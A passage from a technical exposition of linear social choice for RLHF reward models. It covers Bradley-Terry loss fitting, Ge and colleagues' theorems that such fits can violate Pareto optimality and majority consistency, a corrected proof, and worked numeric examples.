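In Example 1, no half-plane contains all three parameter vectors. If we replace voter 1 with a voter whose vector is (1, 2), the ballots become a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c, b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c and b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a. The new voter's vector lies between the other two, and the majority ranking is that voter's ballot.

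Ruling out cycles does not guarantee that a linear model can produce the majority ranking. Suppose each voter in a large electorate must choose one of the three original ballots in Example 1. Any three candidates include one that no ballot ranks between the other two, so cycles cannot occur however many voters choose each ballot. But if the three ballots are equally popular, the majority ranking is still a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. Puppe and Slinko prove that adding the majority ranking of an odd number of voters to such a set of ballots never creates a cycle, so they can assume without loss of generality that the set already contains it. This step does not work for a linear model, because the features determine which rankings it can produce.

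### Restricting the output

Dietrich and List (2009), in *The problem of constrained judgment aggregation*, observe that work on preferences models outside constraints on the output by limiting which options are available. In Example 1, however, all four candidates are available, and a linear model can order any two of them either way. The only restriction is that the model cannot produce certain combinations of pairwise verdicts.

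Judgment aggregation, the study of how to merge several people's yes-or-no judgments on connected questions, deals with restrictions of this kind. In a breach-of-contract case, for example, a court should find the defendant liable exactly when there was an obligation and the defendant violated it. If the judges vote on each question separately, their majority verdicts can together break this rule.

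Most work in the field applies the same constraint to the individual judgments and to the result, but *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints* (Endriss, 2018) uses a rationality constraint to limit what each individual may submit and a feasibility constraint to limit what the group may decide. In one example, five councillors vote on three projects, and the town can afford at most two. Each councillor must support at least one project but may ignore the budget. The projects receive 4, 3 and 3 votes, so the majority rule approves all three, which the town cannot afford.

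One councillor in that example supports all three projects, which corresponds to an unreachable ballot. Ge and colleagues exclude such ballots by assuming that the two constraints are identical. Endriss proves that, for an odd number of voters, majority voting is safe exactly when two conditions hold. First, every permissible ballot must also be a permissible decision, since otherwise the group could unanimously choose something infeasible. Second, any requirement on the decision that links three or more questions and cannot be shortened must follow from a requirement on the ballots that links at most two.

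Linear social choice meets the first condition but generally fails the second. In Example 1, at least one of a, b and c must be ranked below d. Each voter ranks exactly one of them below d, and each voter chooses a different one, so for each of the three, a majority ranks it above d. The requirement cannot be reduced to two of these comparisons, because for any two of the candidates a, b and c, some voter ranks both above d. Ordinary voting also fails the second condition, because ruling out cycles imposes requirements that each link three pairs of candidates. Linearity adds more requirements of this kind.

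Single-peaked ballots can fail the first condition. Suppose the alternatives are tax rates of 0, 1 and 2, the rate is the only feature, and the ballots are 0 ≻ 1 ≻ 2, 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 0 and 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 0. The majority ranking is 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 0, as expected from the theory of single-peaked preferences. A linear model with this one feature can only rank the rates in ascending or descending order, so it can't produce the majority ranking. Single-peakedness makes the ballots easy to aggregate, but it doesn't ensure that a linear model can produce the result.

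Linear preferences do help when linearity restricts only the voters' utilities and the rule may select any candidate. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, study rules that select one candidate for voters whose utilities are linear in the features. They bound distortion, the worst-case loss of total welfare from knowing only the voters' rankings and not the strength of their preferences. The bounds depend on the number of features but not on the number of candidates or voters.

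### Available repairs

Ge and colleagues conclude that essentially all known aggregation rules need some modification to work in a linear model. The simplest change is to keep a rule's objective but search only among rankings the model can produce. This suits the Kemeny rule, which already chooses the best ranking from a list.

Endriss shows that changing the permitted outputs can turn one voting rule into another. If we maximise total agreement with the voters over all pairs and require a complete ranking, we get the Kemeny rule. If the output instead places one winner above all the other candidates and leaves them tied, the same procedure selects the Borda winner. Allowing only rankings that a linear model can produce gives a third rule, and we cannot assume that it has the properties of either.

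Rules that sort candidates by score have no such list to shorten. One way to adapt them is to fill the ranking from the top, giving each position to the highest-scoring candidate that some θ can place there. Another is to fit linear rewards by minimising a loss that penalises disagreement with voters. If each candidate can take any reward and voters compare every pair, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks candidates by Borda score. With linear rewards, the fit has the lowest loss among only the rewards that some θ can produce.

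We could also combine the voters' parameter vectors, for example by adding them. The sum is also a parameter vector, so a linear model can produce the resulting ranking, but the method needs information that the ballots don't contain. In Example 1, doubling voter 1's vector doubles that voter's influence on the sum without changing their ballot.

The remaining option is to relax linearity. Nasipuri and colleagues allow corrections to the linear rewards, which makes every ranking possible, including a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d in Example 1. With θ = (2, 1), the rewards of a, b, c and d are 2, 1, −3 and 0, and a correction of 3.5 raises c's reward to 0.5, between those of b and d.

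## Fitting the model by minimising a loss

The most common way to fit a linear model to people's comparisons is to choose a loss, a formula that penalises a parameter vector θ for disagreeing with the voters, and to look for the θ with the lowest total loss. Because the result is a parameter vector, this method never returns a ranking that a linear model can't produce, as Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all do in Example 1. But when rewards must be linear, minimising a loss can rank b above a even though every voter ranks a above b.

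### The total loss

Write n(a ≻ b) for the number of voters who rank a above b. The total loss of a parameter vector is

L(θ) = Σ n(a ≻ b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different candidates, so each pair appears twice, once for the voters on each side. For a voter who prefers a, the number inside ℓ is the amount by which b's reward exceeds a's. It is negative if θ agrees with the voter and positive if θ disagrees. The function ℓ turns that number into a charge. Three common choices are:

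- the logistic loss, ℓ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)
- the exponential loss, ℓ(x) = eˣ
- the hinge loss, ℓ(x) = max(0, 1 + x), which charges nothing once the preferred candidate leads by at least 1

Minimising the logistic loss fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which a voter prefers a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss for a vote preferring a to b is the negative logarithm of this probability, ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), so minimising the total loss maximises the probability of the observed votes. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred candidate leads by 2, 0.69 when the candidates tie, and 2.13 when the preferred candidate trails by 2. Widening a lead reduces the loss by less and less, while the loss for a large deficit is roughly proportional to the deficit.

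Sometimes no θ attains the minimum. If all voters submit the same ballot, any θ that induces it agrees with everyone on every pair, so doubling θ always lowers the logistic loss. Ge and colleagues therefore let the rule output any reachable ranking whose parameter vectors can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its infimum. With identical ballots, that ranking is the shared ballot.

### Without features, the fit follows the Borda order

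Suppose for now that each candidate can take any reward. The Bradley-Terry fit then ranks the candidates by Borda score, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum, a small change in one candidate's reward leaves the loss unchanged to first order. With n voters who each rank all the candidates, this condition for candidate y is

Σ n · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ n(y ≻ z)

where both sums run over the other candidates z. The right side counts y's wins against every rival on every ballot, which is y's Borda score. The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for y. The fit therefore makes the predicted and actual wins equal for every candidate.

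Adding n/2 to both sides, as if y had tied with itself, makes the left side a sum over all candidates, including y, so it is the same function of r(y) for every y. This function always increases, so a candidate with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the Bradley-Terry model's equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, extended the result to anything that influences people's answers but is missing from the training data, such as differences between voters. Standard preference learning merges all these influences by Borda count.

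Borda satisfies PO, so the unrestricted fit does too. This holds even when no finite rewards minimise the loss. In that case, the candidates fall into groups, and every voter ranks all candidates in a higher group above all those in a lower one. The reward gaps between groups grow without limit, and the fit follows the Borda order within each group.

The Bradley-Terry fit violates PMC, however, because Borda does. In the earlier example with three ballots a ≻ b ≻ c and two ballots b ≻ c ≻ a, the fit puts b first, although the majority ranking starts with a. Noothigattu and colleagues had found violations of PMC that depended on comparing some pairs more often than others, but here every voter compares every pair. Linearity doesn't cause the violation either, because if the three candidates have two features and don't lie on a line, a linear model can produce any reward gaps between them,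 so the linear fit also puts b first.

The equivalence with Borda requires that all pairs come up equally often. When developers sample the comparisons, a response's score is its chance of beating another response drawn at random, so the score depends on which responses they sample. For example, adding ten rewordings of one bad answer raises the scores of responses that beat it.

### What Ge and colleagues proved

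Theorem 3.1 of Ge and colleagues shows that linear rewards destroy the guarantee of PO for a wide range of losses. Besides assuming that ℓ is never negative, the theorem has two conditions:

- Some reward gap costs less than a tie. In symbols, inf ℓ(x) < ℓ(0).
- The loss is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

A function is convex if its slope never falls as x increases, and strictly convex if the slope always rises. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses meet both conditions. So does (1 + x)², which is strictly convex but penalises a candidate for leading by more than 1.

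Every linear rank aggregation rule that minimises such a loss violates both PO and PMC. For each loss, one can choose feature vectors and a profile of reachable ballots such that the rule reverses a unanimous preference and fails to output the majority ranking, even though that ranking is reachable.

The first condition excludes max(0, x), which is zero at a tie. The all-zero vector then has the lowest possible loss, and since it ties all the candidates, minimising the loss doesn't favour any ranking. The convexity condition excludes a loss of 1 for each disagreement, whatever the size of the gap. That loss leads to the Kemeny rule restricted to reachable rankings, which needs a separate analysis.

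### How the proof works

The proof starts with three candidates: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A share p of the voters, more than half, submits a ≻ b ≻ c, and the rest submit the reverse. If the candidate that the majority prefers leads by x, a pair costs

g(x) = p · ℓ(−x) + (1 − p) · ℓ(x)

per voter. Candidate c always has a reward of 0, so the total is g(r(a) − r(b)) + g(r(b)) + g(r(a)).

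With these features, θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) and θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a), so a linear model can give a and b any rewards. For a fixed r(a), the loss is lowest when r(b) is halfway between r(a) and r(c), because g is convex. This makes θ₂ zero, so the best parameter vector points along (1, 0). For the Bradley-Terry fit with p = 2/3, the vector is about (0.468, 0), and the rewards of a, b and c are about 0.936, 0.468 and 0.

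If the loss is convex but not strictly convex, other positions for b may give an equally low loss. Ge and colleagues handle this by choosing p to suit the loss. They show that for some p, every optimal θ has θ₁ above a positive number A₃ and θ₂ below a number A₄.

The next step adds a near-copy of each candidate. For small positive numbers ε and δ, the copies are

- a′ = a + (−ε, 0)
- b′ = b + (−ε, 0)
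- c′ = c + (−ε, δε)

If ε were 0, each copy would coincide with its original. Every pair among a, b and c would then appear four times, and each of the three pairs that consist of a candidate and its own copy would add ℓ(0). The loss would be four times the original loss plus the constant 3ℓ(0), so the optimal θ would be the same.

The reward of c′ minus that of c is ε(−θ₁ + δθ₂). In the proof, δ is small enough that −θ₁ + δθ₂ is negative for every θ that is optimal for the original three candidates. Every such θ therefore ranks c′ below c, however slightly the copy is moved from the original.

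It remains to show that the optimum doesn't jump when ε becomes positive. The voters disagree about a, b and c, so a very large θ gives some of them a very large loss. The total would then exceed 15ℓ(0), the loss of the all-zero vector on the 15 pairs, so every optimal θ lies in a bounded region. Within that region, the loss changes continuously with both θ and ε. Berge's maximum theorem then implies that for small enough ε, every optimal θ stays close to an optimal θ for ε = 0 and still puts c′ below c.

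If every voter ranks c′ above c, this violates PO. It also violates PMC, because the larger group's ballot, a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ b′ ≻ c′ ≻ c, is the majority ranking and is reachable.

In the remaining case, the loss is lower when the preferred candidate trails, as with (x − 1)². With one voter and two candidates, minimising such a loss reverses the voter's preference.

### A mistake in the proof and how to correct it

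Nasipuri and colleagues report in a footnote that the proof contains an incorrect θ but that the theorem still holds. The mistake concerns the larger group of voters, to whom Ge and colleagues assign the parameter vector (1, 1). They say that c′ then has reward (1 − δ)ε, but its features are (−ε, δε), so its reward is −(1 − δ)ε. This is negative because δ is below 1 in the proof, so the larger group ranks c′ below c. Ranking c′ below c therefore doesn't violate a unanimous preference.

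The vector (1, K) corrects the proof for any K greater than 1/δ. It gives c′ the reward ε(Kδ − 1), which is positive. The other rewards are 2 + K for a, 2 + K − ε for a′, 1 + K for b, 1 + K − ε for b′ and 0 for c. With ε and δ below 1, these rewards give the order the proof needs. The smaller group's vector, (−1, 0), is already correct, and nothing else has to change because the loss depends on the ballots, not on the parameter vectors that produce them.

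*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* instead keeps the vector (1, 1) in its simulation and sets δ = 2, noting that the larger group ranks c′ above c only if δ is greater than 1. This also works for the Bradley-Terry fit, because the best θ for the original three candidates has θ₂ = 0, which makes −θ₁ + δθ₂ negative for any δ. But a loss with several optimal vectors may require a small δ, so changing K is the safer correction.

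### Example 2

Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the construction needs only one near-copy, so four candidates are enough. Three are too few for the Bradley-Terry fit. If three candidates don't lie on a line, the linear restriction has no effect, and the fit follows the Borda order. If they do, a linear model can produce only one ranking and its reverse, so voters who agree on one pair agree on all of them.

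Example 2 has four candidates and three voters. It is the corrected construction with only c copied, the copy named e, and all features multiplied by 100. In the proof's notation, p = 2/3, ε = 0.02, δ = 1/2 and K = 3.

| Candidate | Features | Voters 1 and 2: (1, 3) | Voter 3: (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (200, 100) | 500 | −200 |
| b | (100, 100) | 400 | −100 |
| e | (−2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

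Voters 1 and 2 submit a ≻ b ≻ e ≻ c, and voter 3 submits e ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a. All three rank e above c, so PO requires e above c. The majority ranking is the ballot of voters 1 and 2, so it is reachable, and PMC requires the whole ranking.

The Bradley-Terry fit gives θ ≈ (0.00318, 0.00225). The rewards of a, b, c and e are about 0.860, 0.542, 0 and −0.004, so the output is a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ e, which violates both properties.

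We can check the fit by hand, using θ to one more digit, (0.003177, 0.002245). For each pair, we subtract the fitted probability that a voter prefers the first candidate from the share of voters who do, then multiply the difference vector by the result. The product shows which way the pair pulls θ and how strongly.

| Pair | Difference vector | Share | Fitted probability | Pull on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
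| a over b | (100, 0) | 0.667 | 0.579 | (8.79, 0) |
| a over c | (200, 100) | 0.667 | 0.703 | (−7.19, −3.60) |
| a over e | (202, 99) | 0.667 | 0.703 | (−7.44, −3.65) |
| b over c | (100, 100) | 0.667 | 0.632 | (3.43, 3.43) |
| b over e | (102, 99) | 0.667 | 0.633 | (3.41, 3.31) |
| e over c | (−2, 1) | 1 | 0.499 | (−1.00, 0.50) |

The gradient of the loss is −3 times the sum of the last column. Both components of that sum are zero, apart from rounding. The difference vectors point in more than one direction, so the loss is strictly convex in θ and this is the only minimum.

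If each candidate can take any reward, without the linear restriction, the same votes and loss give a sensible result. The fitted rewards for a, b, e and c are about 1.51, 1.14, 1.14 and 0. They rank the candidates in the same order as the Borda scores of 6, 5, 5 and 2, with e far above c.

### Why the fit reverses a unanimous preference

Voters 1 and 2 disagree with voter 3 about every pair except e and c. For a pair that splits the voters two to one, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69, because the model then predicts a two-to-one split. A larger gap increases the loss because the dissenting voter's term keeps growing. The five contested pairs can't all have a gap of 0.69, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c. Minimising the total loss instead gives them gaps between 0.32 and 0.86.

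The difference vectors of the contested pairs are between 100 and 225 long. To keep their gaps below 1, θ must be tiny, and its length is about 0.0039. The difference vector of e and c is only 2.24 long. Even if θ kept its length and pointed straight along that vector, e would lead c by less than 0.009, and each voter's loss on the pair would fall only from 0.695 to 0.689. Getting this pair right would therefore barely reduce the loss, while turning θ that far would rank a below both b and c, against the majority's preference.

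The contested pairs also determine the direction of θ, and they pull it away from every voter's preferences. The voters' own parameter vectors lie at 72° and 180°, and any θ between those angles would respect every preference the two groups share. The fitted θ lies at 35° because, given the positions of a, b and c, a vector near (1, 0) spreads out their rewards most efficiently. For e to rank above c, θ₂ would have to be more than twice θ₁.

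The unanimous pair has some effect on the fit. If we drop the comparison of e with c from the loss, the fit moves to about (0.0036, 0.0016), and the reward of e falls from −0.0041 to −0.0055. We would have to count that comparison just over four times for e and c to have equal rewards. If e were ten times closer to c, at (−0.2, 0.1), we would have to count it about forty times.

The mistake barely affects the total loss. The loss is 11.716 at the fitted θ and 11.725 at the best θ that gives e and c equal scores. This is an increase of less than 0.1%, so a developer who monitors only the loss would not notice the difference.

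The reversal requires disagreement among the voters. With only voters 1 and 2, θ could grow without limit along (1, 3), and the fit would output their ballot, with e above c. Adding voter 3 reverses the pair, even though voter 3 also ranks e above c. This happens because voter 3 disagrees with the other two about a and b, which stops θ from growing without limit.

### A single voter and a limit on θ

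Hollender and Kraiczy isolate the role of the limit with a one-voter example. The candidates are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ), and the voter's parameter vector is (ε, 1), with ε between 0 and 1 and δ very small. The voter's rewards for a, c and b are ε, δ(1 − ε) and 0, so the ballot is a ≻ c ≻ b.

Without a limit on the length of θ, the loss approaches zero as θ grows in the direction of the voter's vector, and the fitted ranking matches the ballot. Hollender and Kraiczy instead require θ to have length 1. As δ shrinks, c and b become almost indistinguishable, so their pair contributes about ln 2 to the loss whatever θ is. The other two pairs each contribute about ln(1 + e^(−θ₁)), which is lowest when θ₁ is as large as possible. The best θ is therefore close to (1, 0), and it ranks b above c, which contradicts the only voter.

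With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, for example, the best θ of length 1 is about (0.998, 0.055). It gives a, b and c the rewards 0.998, 0 and −0.094.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on θ to a finite budget. Comparisons with long difference vectors, or in directions that occur often, have more influence on how that budget is allocated. In Example 2, the limit comes from disagreement between the voters. Developers may also impose one explicitly, as Nasipuri and colleagues do by keeping every weight between −1 and 1.

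### Are the counterexamples contrived?

The theorem places e, a near-copy of c, at one chosen position, but the fit also reverses the pair at many others. When e is very close to c, all three voters rank e above c for directions within a range of 72°, and the fit reverses the pair in 47° of that range, or about two thirds of it. The example requires only that the agreed difference be much shorter than the disputed ones. In real data, two responses that differ by one small improvement could easily form such a pair.

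The reversed pair can also be at the top of the ranking. If we reverse the sign of every feature in Example 2, all the ballots reverse, but the fitted θ stays the same. The voters then unanimously rank c above e, and two of the three rank c first, but the fit puts e first with a reward of 0.004. So the rule can choose a winner that every voter ranks below another candidate. It also violates majority consistency.

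How much such a small gap matters depends on later training. In the idealised version of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues describe, this training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where β measures how strongly the training optimises for reward. The reversed example shifts the odds between e and c in favour of e by 4% when β = 10 and by 51% when β = 100.

Neither the theorem nor these examples show how often such reversals occur. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods. The simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* used the theorem's construction, so it doesn't measure their frequency either. In that simulation, the top candidate was equally bad for the worse-off group of voters under the Bradley-Terry fit and under a rule that guarantees PO.

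Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals on real rankings from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine experiment. Each person in a group of five ranked the same four statements, which a language model had written on a topic for debate. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 of these groups, turned the 2,000 statements into vectors with 768 features and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry model to all the rankings together. The fitted model reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which a group was unanimous and 22.7% of the other pairs with a majority. A linear method they designed to reduce reversals lowered these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%, so most of the reversals were avoidable.

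With fewer features, the fit reversed more unanimous pairs (3.3% with 500 features and 8.3% with 150), but the competing method reversed even more (5.1% and 9.3%). This is probably because the Bradley-Terry loss adds a penalty for each of the five people contradicted, while the competing method treats a unanimous pair like any other majority pair. On real data, a rule that can violate PO may therefore violate it less often than an alternative.

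These percentages don't measure how often the mechanism in Example 2 occurs. Nasipuri and colleagues don't assume that the ballots are reachable, so a linear model may be unable to respect all the unanimous preferences at once. They also limited the size of the weights, which can cause reversals by itself, and stopped each fit after at most 100 steps, possibly before it reached the minimum.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial and small neural reward models can still contradict a unanimous preference, but that linear ones cannot when the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length. Ge and colleagues show that fitting the model to majority verdicts instead of individual votes restores pairwise majority consistency (PMC) but not Pareto optimality (PO).

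## Why majority results alone are not enough

In Example 2, voter 3's disagreement with the other two keeps θ short, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks e and c in the opposite order from all three voters. One fix is to fit the model only to which alternative the majority prefers in each pair, ignoring the size of the majority.

### The majority-label loss

Ge and colleagues define the loss

L_maj(θ) = Σ ℓ(r(b) − r(a))

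where the sum runs over the ordered pairs (a, b) for which more than half the voters prefer a to b. Each pair counts once, whether the vote was 2 to 1 or unanimous, and a tied pair doesn't count at all.

In Example 2, the majority agrees with voters 1 and 2 on every pair, so voter 3 no longer affects the fit, and θ can grow without limit along (1, 3), the vector of the larger group. At (1, 3), e leads c by 1 and all the other gaps are at least 99, so the logistic loss is about 0.31. It falls to about 0.00005 at (10, 30). The fit therefore outputs a ≻ b ≻ e ≻ c, which satisfies both PMC and PO.

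Theorem 3.6 of Ge and colleagues shows that the repair always achieves PMC if the loss ℓ never decreases as its argument rises and some gap has a lower loss than a tie. Suppose the majority ranking exists and some parameter vector θ induces it. Multiplying θ by larger and larger numbers widens every lead in that ranking, so the loss on each pair approaches the infimum of ℓ, and the total loss approaches the lowest that any parameter vector could achieve.

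Any other ranking reverses the majority's preference on at least one pair. A parameter vector that induces such a ranking scores the majority's preferred candidate in that pair no higher than the other, so the loss on that pair is at least ℓ(0). The loss on every other pair is at least the infimum of ℓ. For every such vector, the total loss therefore exceeds the lowest possible total by at least ℓ(0) minus the infimum, so the rule can't output that ranking. With the logistic loss, the excess is at least ln 2, about 0.69.

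The proof requires a loss that never increases as a lead grows, but the loss need not be convex. The squared loss (1 + x)² doesn't qualify because it increases as a lead grows beyond 1. On the majority verdicts of Example 2, its minimum is at about (0.0048, 0.0028), which again puts e below c.

The proof also requires that the length of θ be unbounded. With one voter, the majority results are that voter's own preferences, so the majority-label loss equals the ordinary loss. Hollender and Kraiczy's one-voter example still applies, and it shows that when θ must have length 1, the fitted model can contradict the majority ranking even if a linear model can produce that ranking.

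PMC also guarantees nothing when the majorities form a cycle. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, even with three labellers.

### The impossibility theorem

If a majority-only rule satisfied PO, it would also satisfy PMC. When a profile has a reachable majority ranking, the majority verdicts are the same as if every voter had submitted that ranking, so the rule must give the same output in both cases. PO requires the rule to output the shared ranking when all voters submit it, so the rule must also output that ranking for the original profile.

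Ge and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.7 that every majority-only linear rank aggregation rule violates Pareto optimality (PO) for some set of candidates. This includes the majority-label fit with any loss, provided that it breaks ties consistently.

The proof uses nine candidates with four features. Candidates p₁ to p₄ are at the four unit vectors, so p₂, for example, is at (0, 1, 0, 0). Candidates n₁ to n₄ are at the opposite points, and candidate c* is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). The majority verdicts are as follows:

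- c* beats every other candidate.
- Every p beats every n.
- p₁ beats p₂ and p₃, p₂ beats p₃ and p₄, p₃ beats p₄, and p₄ beats p₁.
- The verdicts among the n candidates are the reverse, so n₂ beats n₁ because p₁ beats p₂.

Like s in the seven-candidate instance, c* lies in the convex hull of the other candidates, so no linear model can rank it first. A majority-only rule must therefore choose which candidate to rank above c* using only the majority results.

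### Five voters behind the same verdicts

Ge and colleagues show that every choice is wrong for some profile with these verdicts. Each voter in their profiles ranks one p first, c* second, then the other three p candidates, and finally the n candidates in the reverse of the voter's order for the p candidates. The vector (1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), for example, induces

p₁ ≻ c* ≻ p₂ ≻ p₃ ≻ p₄ ≻ n₄ ≻ n₃ ≻ n₂ ≻ n₁

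because c* has a reward of 0.32, just above p₂'s 0.3. Rearranging the four weights gives every other ballot of this form, so all the ballots are reachable.

The order of the p candidates determines the whole ballot. In the table, 2134 means p₂, p₁, p₃, p₄, with c* inserted after p₂.

| Candidate that the rule puts above c* | Ballots of the five voters |
|---|---|
| p₁ | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 |
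| p₂ | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 |
| p₃ | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 |
| p₄ | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 |

In each row, no voter ranks the named candidate first and every voter ranks c* second, so all five voters prefer c* to the named candidate. If the rule instead puts one of the n candidates above c*, any of the four profiles shows the violation, because every voter ranks c* above all the n candidates.

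It remains to check that the profiles produce the stated verdicts. For the first row, with the voters numbered from left to right, the results are:

| Verdict | Voters in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ over p₂ | 2, 4, 5 | 3–2 |
| p₁ over p₃ | 1, 4, 5 | 3–2 |
| p₄ over p₁ | 3, 4, 5 | 3–2 |
| p₂ over p₃ | 1, 4, 5 | 3–2 |
| p₂ over p₄ | 1, 2, 3 | 3–2 |
| p₃ over p₄ | 1, 2, 3 | 3–2 |
| c* over p₁ | all | 5–0 |
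| c* over p₂ | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4–1 |
| c* over p₃ | 1, 4, 5 | 3–2 |
| c* over p₄ | 1, 2, 3 | 3–2 |

The form of the ballots determines the other 26 pairs. All five voters rank c* and every p above every n, which settles 20 of them. The remaining six pairs are between n candidates and mirror the first six rows. The other three profiles pass the same check.

Ranking p₁ above c* contradicts all five voters in the first profile but only three of the five in the second. A rule that uses only majority results treats the two profiles the same.

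### A smaller instance

Five candidates with three features are enough for the same argument. Let q₁ = (1, 0, 0), q₂ = (0, 1, 0), q₃ = (0, 0, 1) and q₄ = (−1, −1, −1), and let o be their average, (0, 0, 0). As the average of the others, o can't come first. Consider four possible ballots:

| Ballot | Ranking | Parameter vector |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ | q₁ ≻ o ≻ q₂ ≻ q₃ ≻ q₄ | (6, −1, −2) |
| B₂ | q₂ ≻ o ≻ q₁ ≻ q₃ ≻ q₄ | (−1, 6, −2) |
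| B₃ | q₃ ≻ o ≻ q₁ ≻ q₂ ≻ q₄ | (−1, −2, 6) |
| B₄ | q₄ ≻ o ≻ q₁ ≻ q₂ ≻ q₃ | (−1, −2, −3) |

Suppose three voters submit three different ballots from this list. Whichever ballot is missing, the majority ranking is o ≻ q₁ ≻ q₂ ≻ q₃ ≻ q₄, because at most one of the four ballots contradicts it on any given pair. The output must put some q above o. If it puts q₁ above o, the violation occurs in the profile without B₁, where all three voters rank o above q₁ because B₁ is the only ballot that ranks q₁ above o. The same argument applies to q₂, q₃ and q₄.

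The majority-label Bradley-Terry fit gives q₁, q₂, o, q₃ and q₄ rewards of about 1.74, 0.52, 0, −0.52 and −1.74. It therefore ranks q₁ first when the voters submit B₂, B₃ and B₄, although all three prefer o to q₁.

A triangle with a candidate at its centre, as in Example 1, has too few corners for this argument. If no voter ranked a above d, every voter would rank b or c above d. Then at least half the voters would rank b above d, or at least half would rank c above d, so d couldn't beat both.

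The smaller instance also better fits a remark by Ge and colleagues, who write that the profile in their proof has a majority ranking that isn't reachable. Their profile has no majority ranking, because its majorities contain the cycle p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄. This slip doesn't affect the theorem.

### Why Copeland can do without vote counts

The Copeland rule, which sorts candidates by the number of others they beat, is also majority-only, yet it satisfies PO when every ranking is available. When there are no ties, x is said to cover y if x beats y and every candidate that y beats. By the earlier proof that Copeland satisfies PO, x covers y whenever every voter prefers x to y. A candidate always has a higher Copeland score than any candidate it covers, so Copeland ranks x above y in every pair that could be unanimous, even though majority results don't show which pairs are.

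A candidate is dominated if every voter prefers the same other candidate to it. In *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality*, Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein (2016) prove that, when voters can submit any ranking, the candidates that majority results guarantee to be undominated are exactly those that no other candidate covers. In the nine-candidate instance, c* covers all the others, so it is the only candidate guaranteed to be undominated, but no linear model can rank it first.

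Their theorem shows that any majority verdicts can come from a profile in which every covered candidate is dominated. It doesn't replace the four profiles of Ge and colleagues, because such a profile for the nine candidates would require every voter to rank c* first, and no reachable ballot does. Ge and colleagues therefore use a different profile for each p that might rank above c*.

Even without a linear restriction, some majority-only rules violate PO. One example is the top cycle, the smallest set of candidates that all beat every candidate outside it. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) notes that this set can include dominated candidates. Suppose three voters submit w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z, x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w and y ≻ z ≻ w ≻ x. By majority, w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w, so the top cycle contains all four candidates, even though every voter prefers y to z.

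A linear rule sometimes has to break a covering relation. To do so without contradicting every voter, it needs information about which majorities are unanimous. The margin of victory isn't enough without the number of voters, because a margin of three votes could come from a result of 3–0 or 4–1.

Using the full vote counts doesn't guarantee a good ranking. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit uses them, but with ballots B₂, B₃ and B₄ it still ranks q₁ above o. Ge and colleagues' rule avoids this by imposing the unanimous pairs as constraints. Nasipuri and colleagues instead respond to the impossibility by relaxing linearity.

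### Majority labels with unrestricted rewards

Xiao and colleagues study the majority-label loss in its logistic form, but let each candidate take any reward. They prove that the fitted rewards then rank candidates by Copeland score. The method therefore satisfies PO, PMC and majority consistency, and always ranks a Condorcet winner first. They call it Copeland RLHF and present it as a simpler alternative to Ge and colleagues' rule.

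Their proof is the earlier one for the Borda order, with majority wins in place of Borda scores. Let w_k be the number of candidates that candidate k beats. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to k's reward to zero gives

w_k = Σ σ(r(k) − r(j))

where the sum runs over the other candidates j. The right side is the number of wins that the fitted model predicts for k.

The proof assumes that finite rewards minimise the loss, which is false whenever a Condorcet winner exists. A candidate that beats all m − 1 others would need m − 1 predicted wins, but with finite rewards each of the m − 1 terms in that sum is less than 1. The result still holds if we let reward gaps grow without limit, as in the Borda case.

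Under a linear restriction, the step that fails is setting the derivative for each candidate's reward to zero separately. Changing one weight in θ changes the rewards of all candidates that have a nonzero value for that feature, so there is only one condition per feature. Writing ŵ_k for the predicted wins, the conditions together are

Σ (w_k − ŵ_k) · x_k = 0

The errors for individual candidates can be large as long as they cancel out when weighted by the feature vectors. In Example 1, the majority-label Bradley-Terry fit is about (1.29, 0), with these results:

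| Candidate | Reward | Actual wins | Predicted wins | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.29 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| c | −1.29 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The features of a, b and c add up to (0, 0), and d's features are also (0, 0), so the weighted errors cancel. Candidate c beats d but gets a lower reward, and b gets the same reward as d despite having two more wins.

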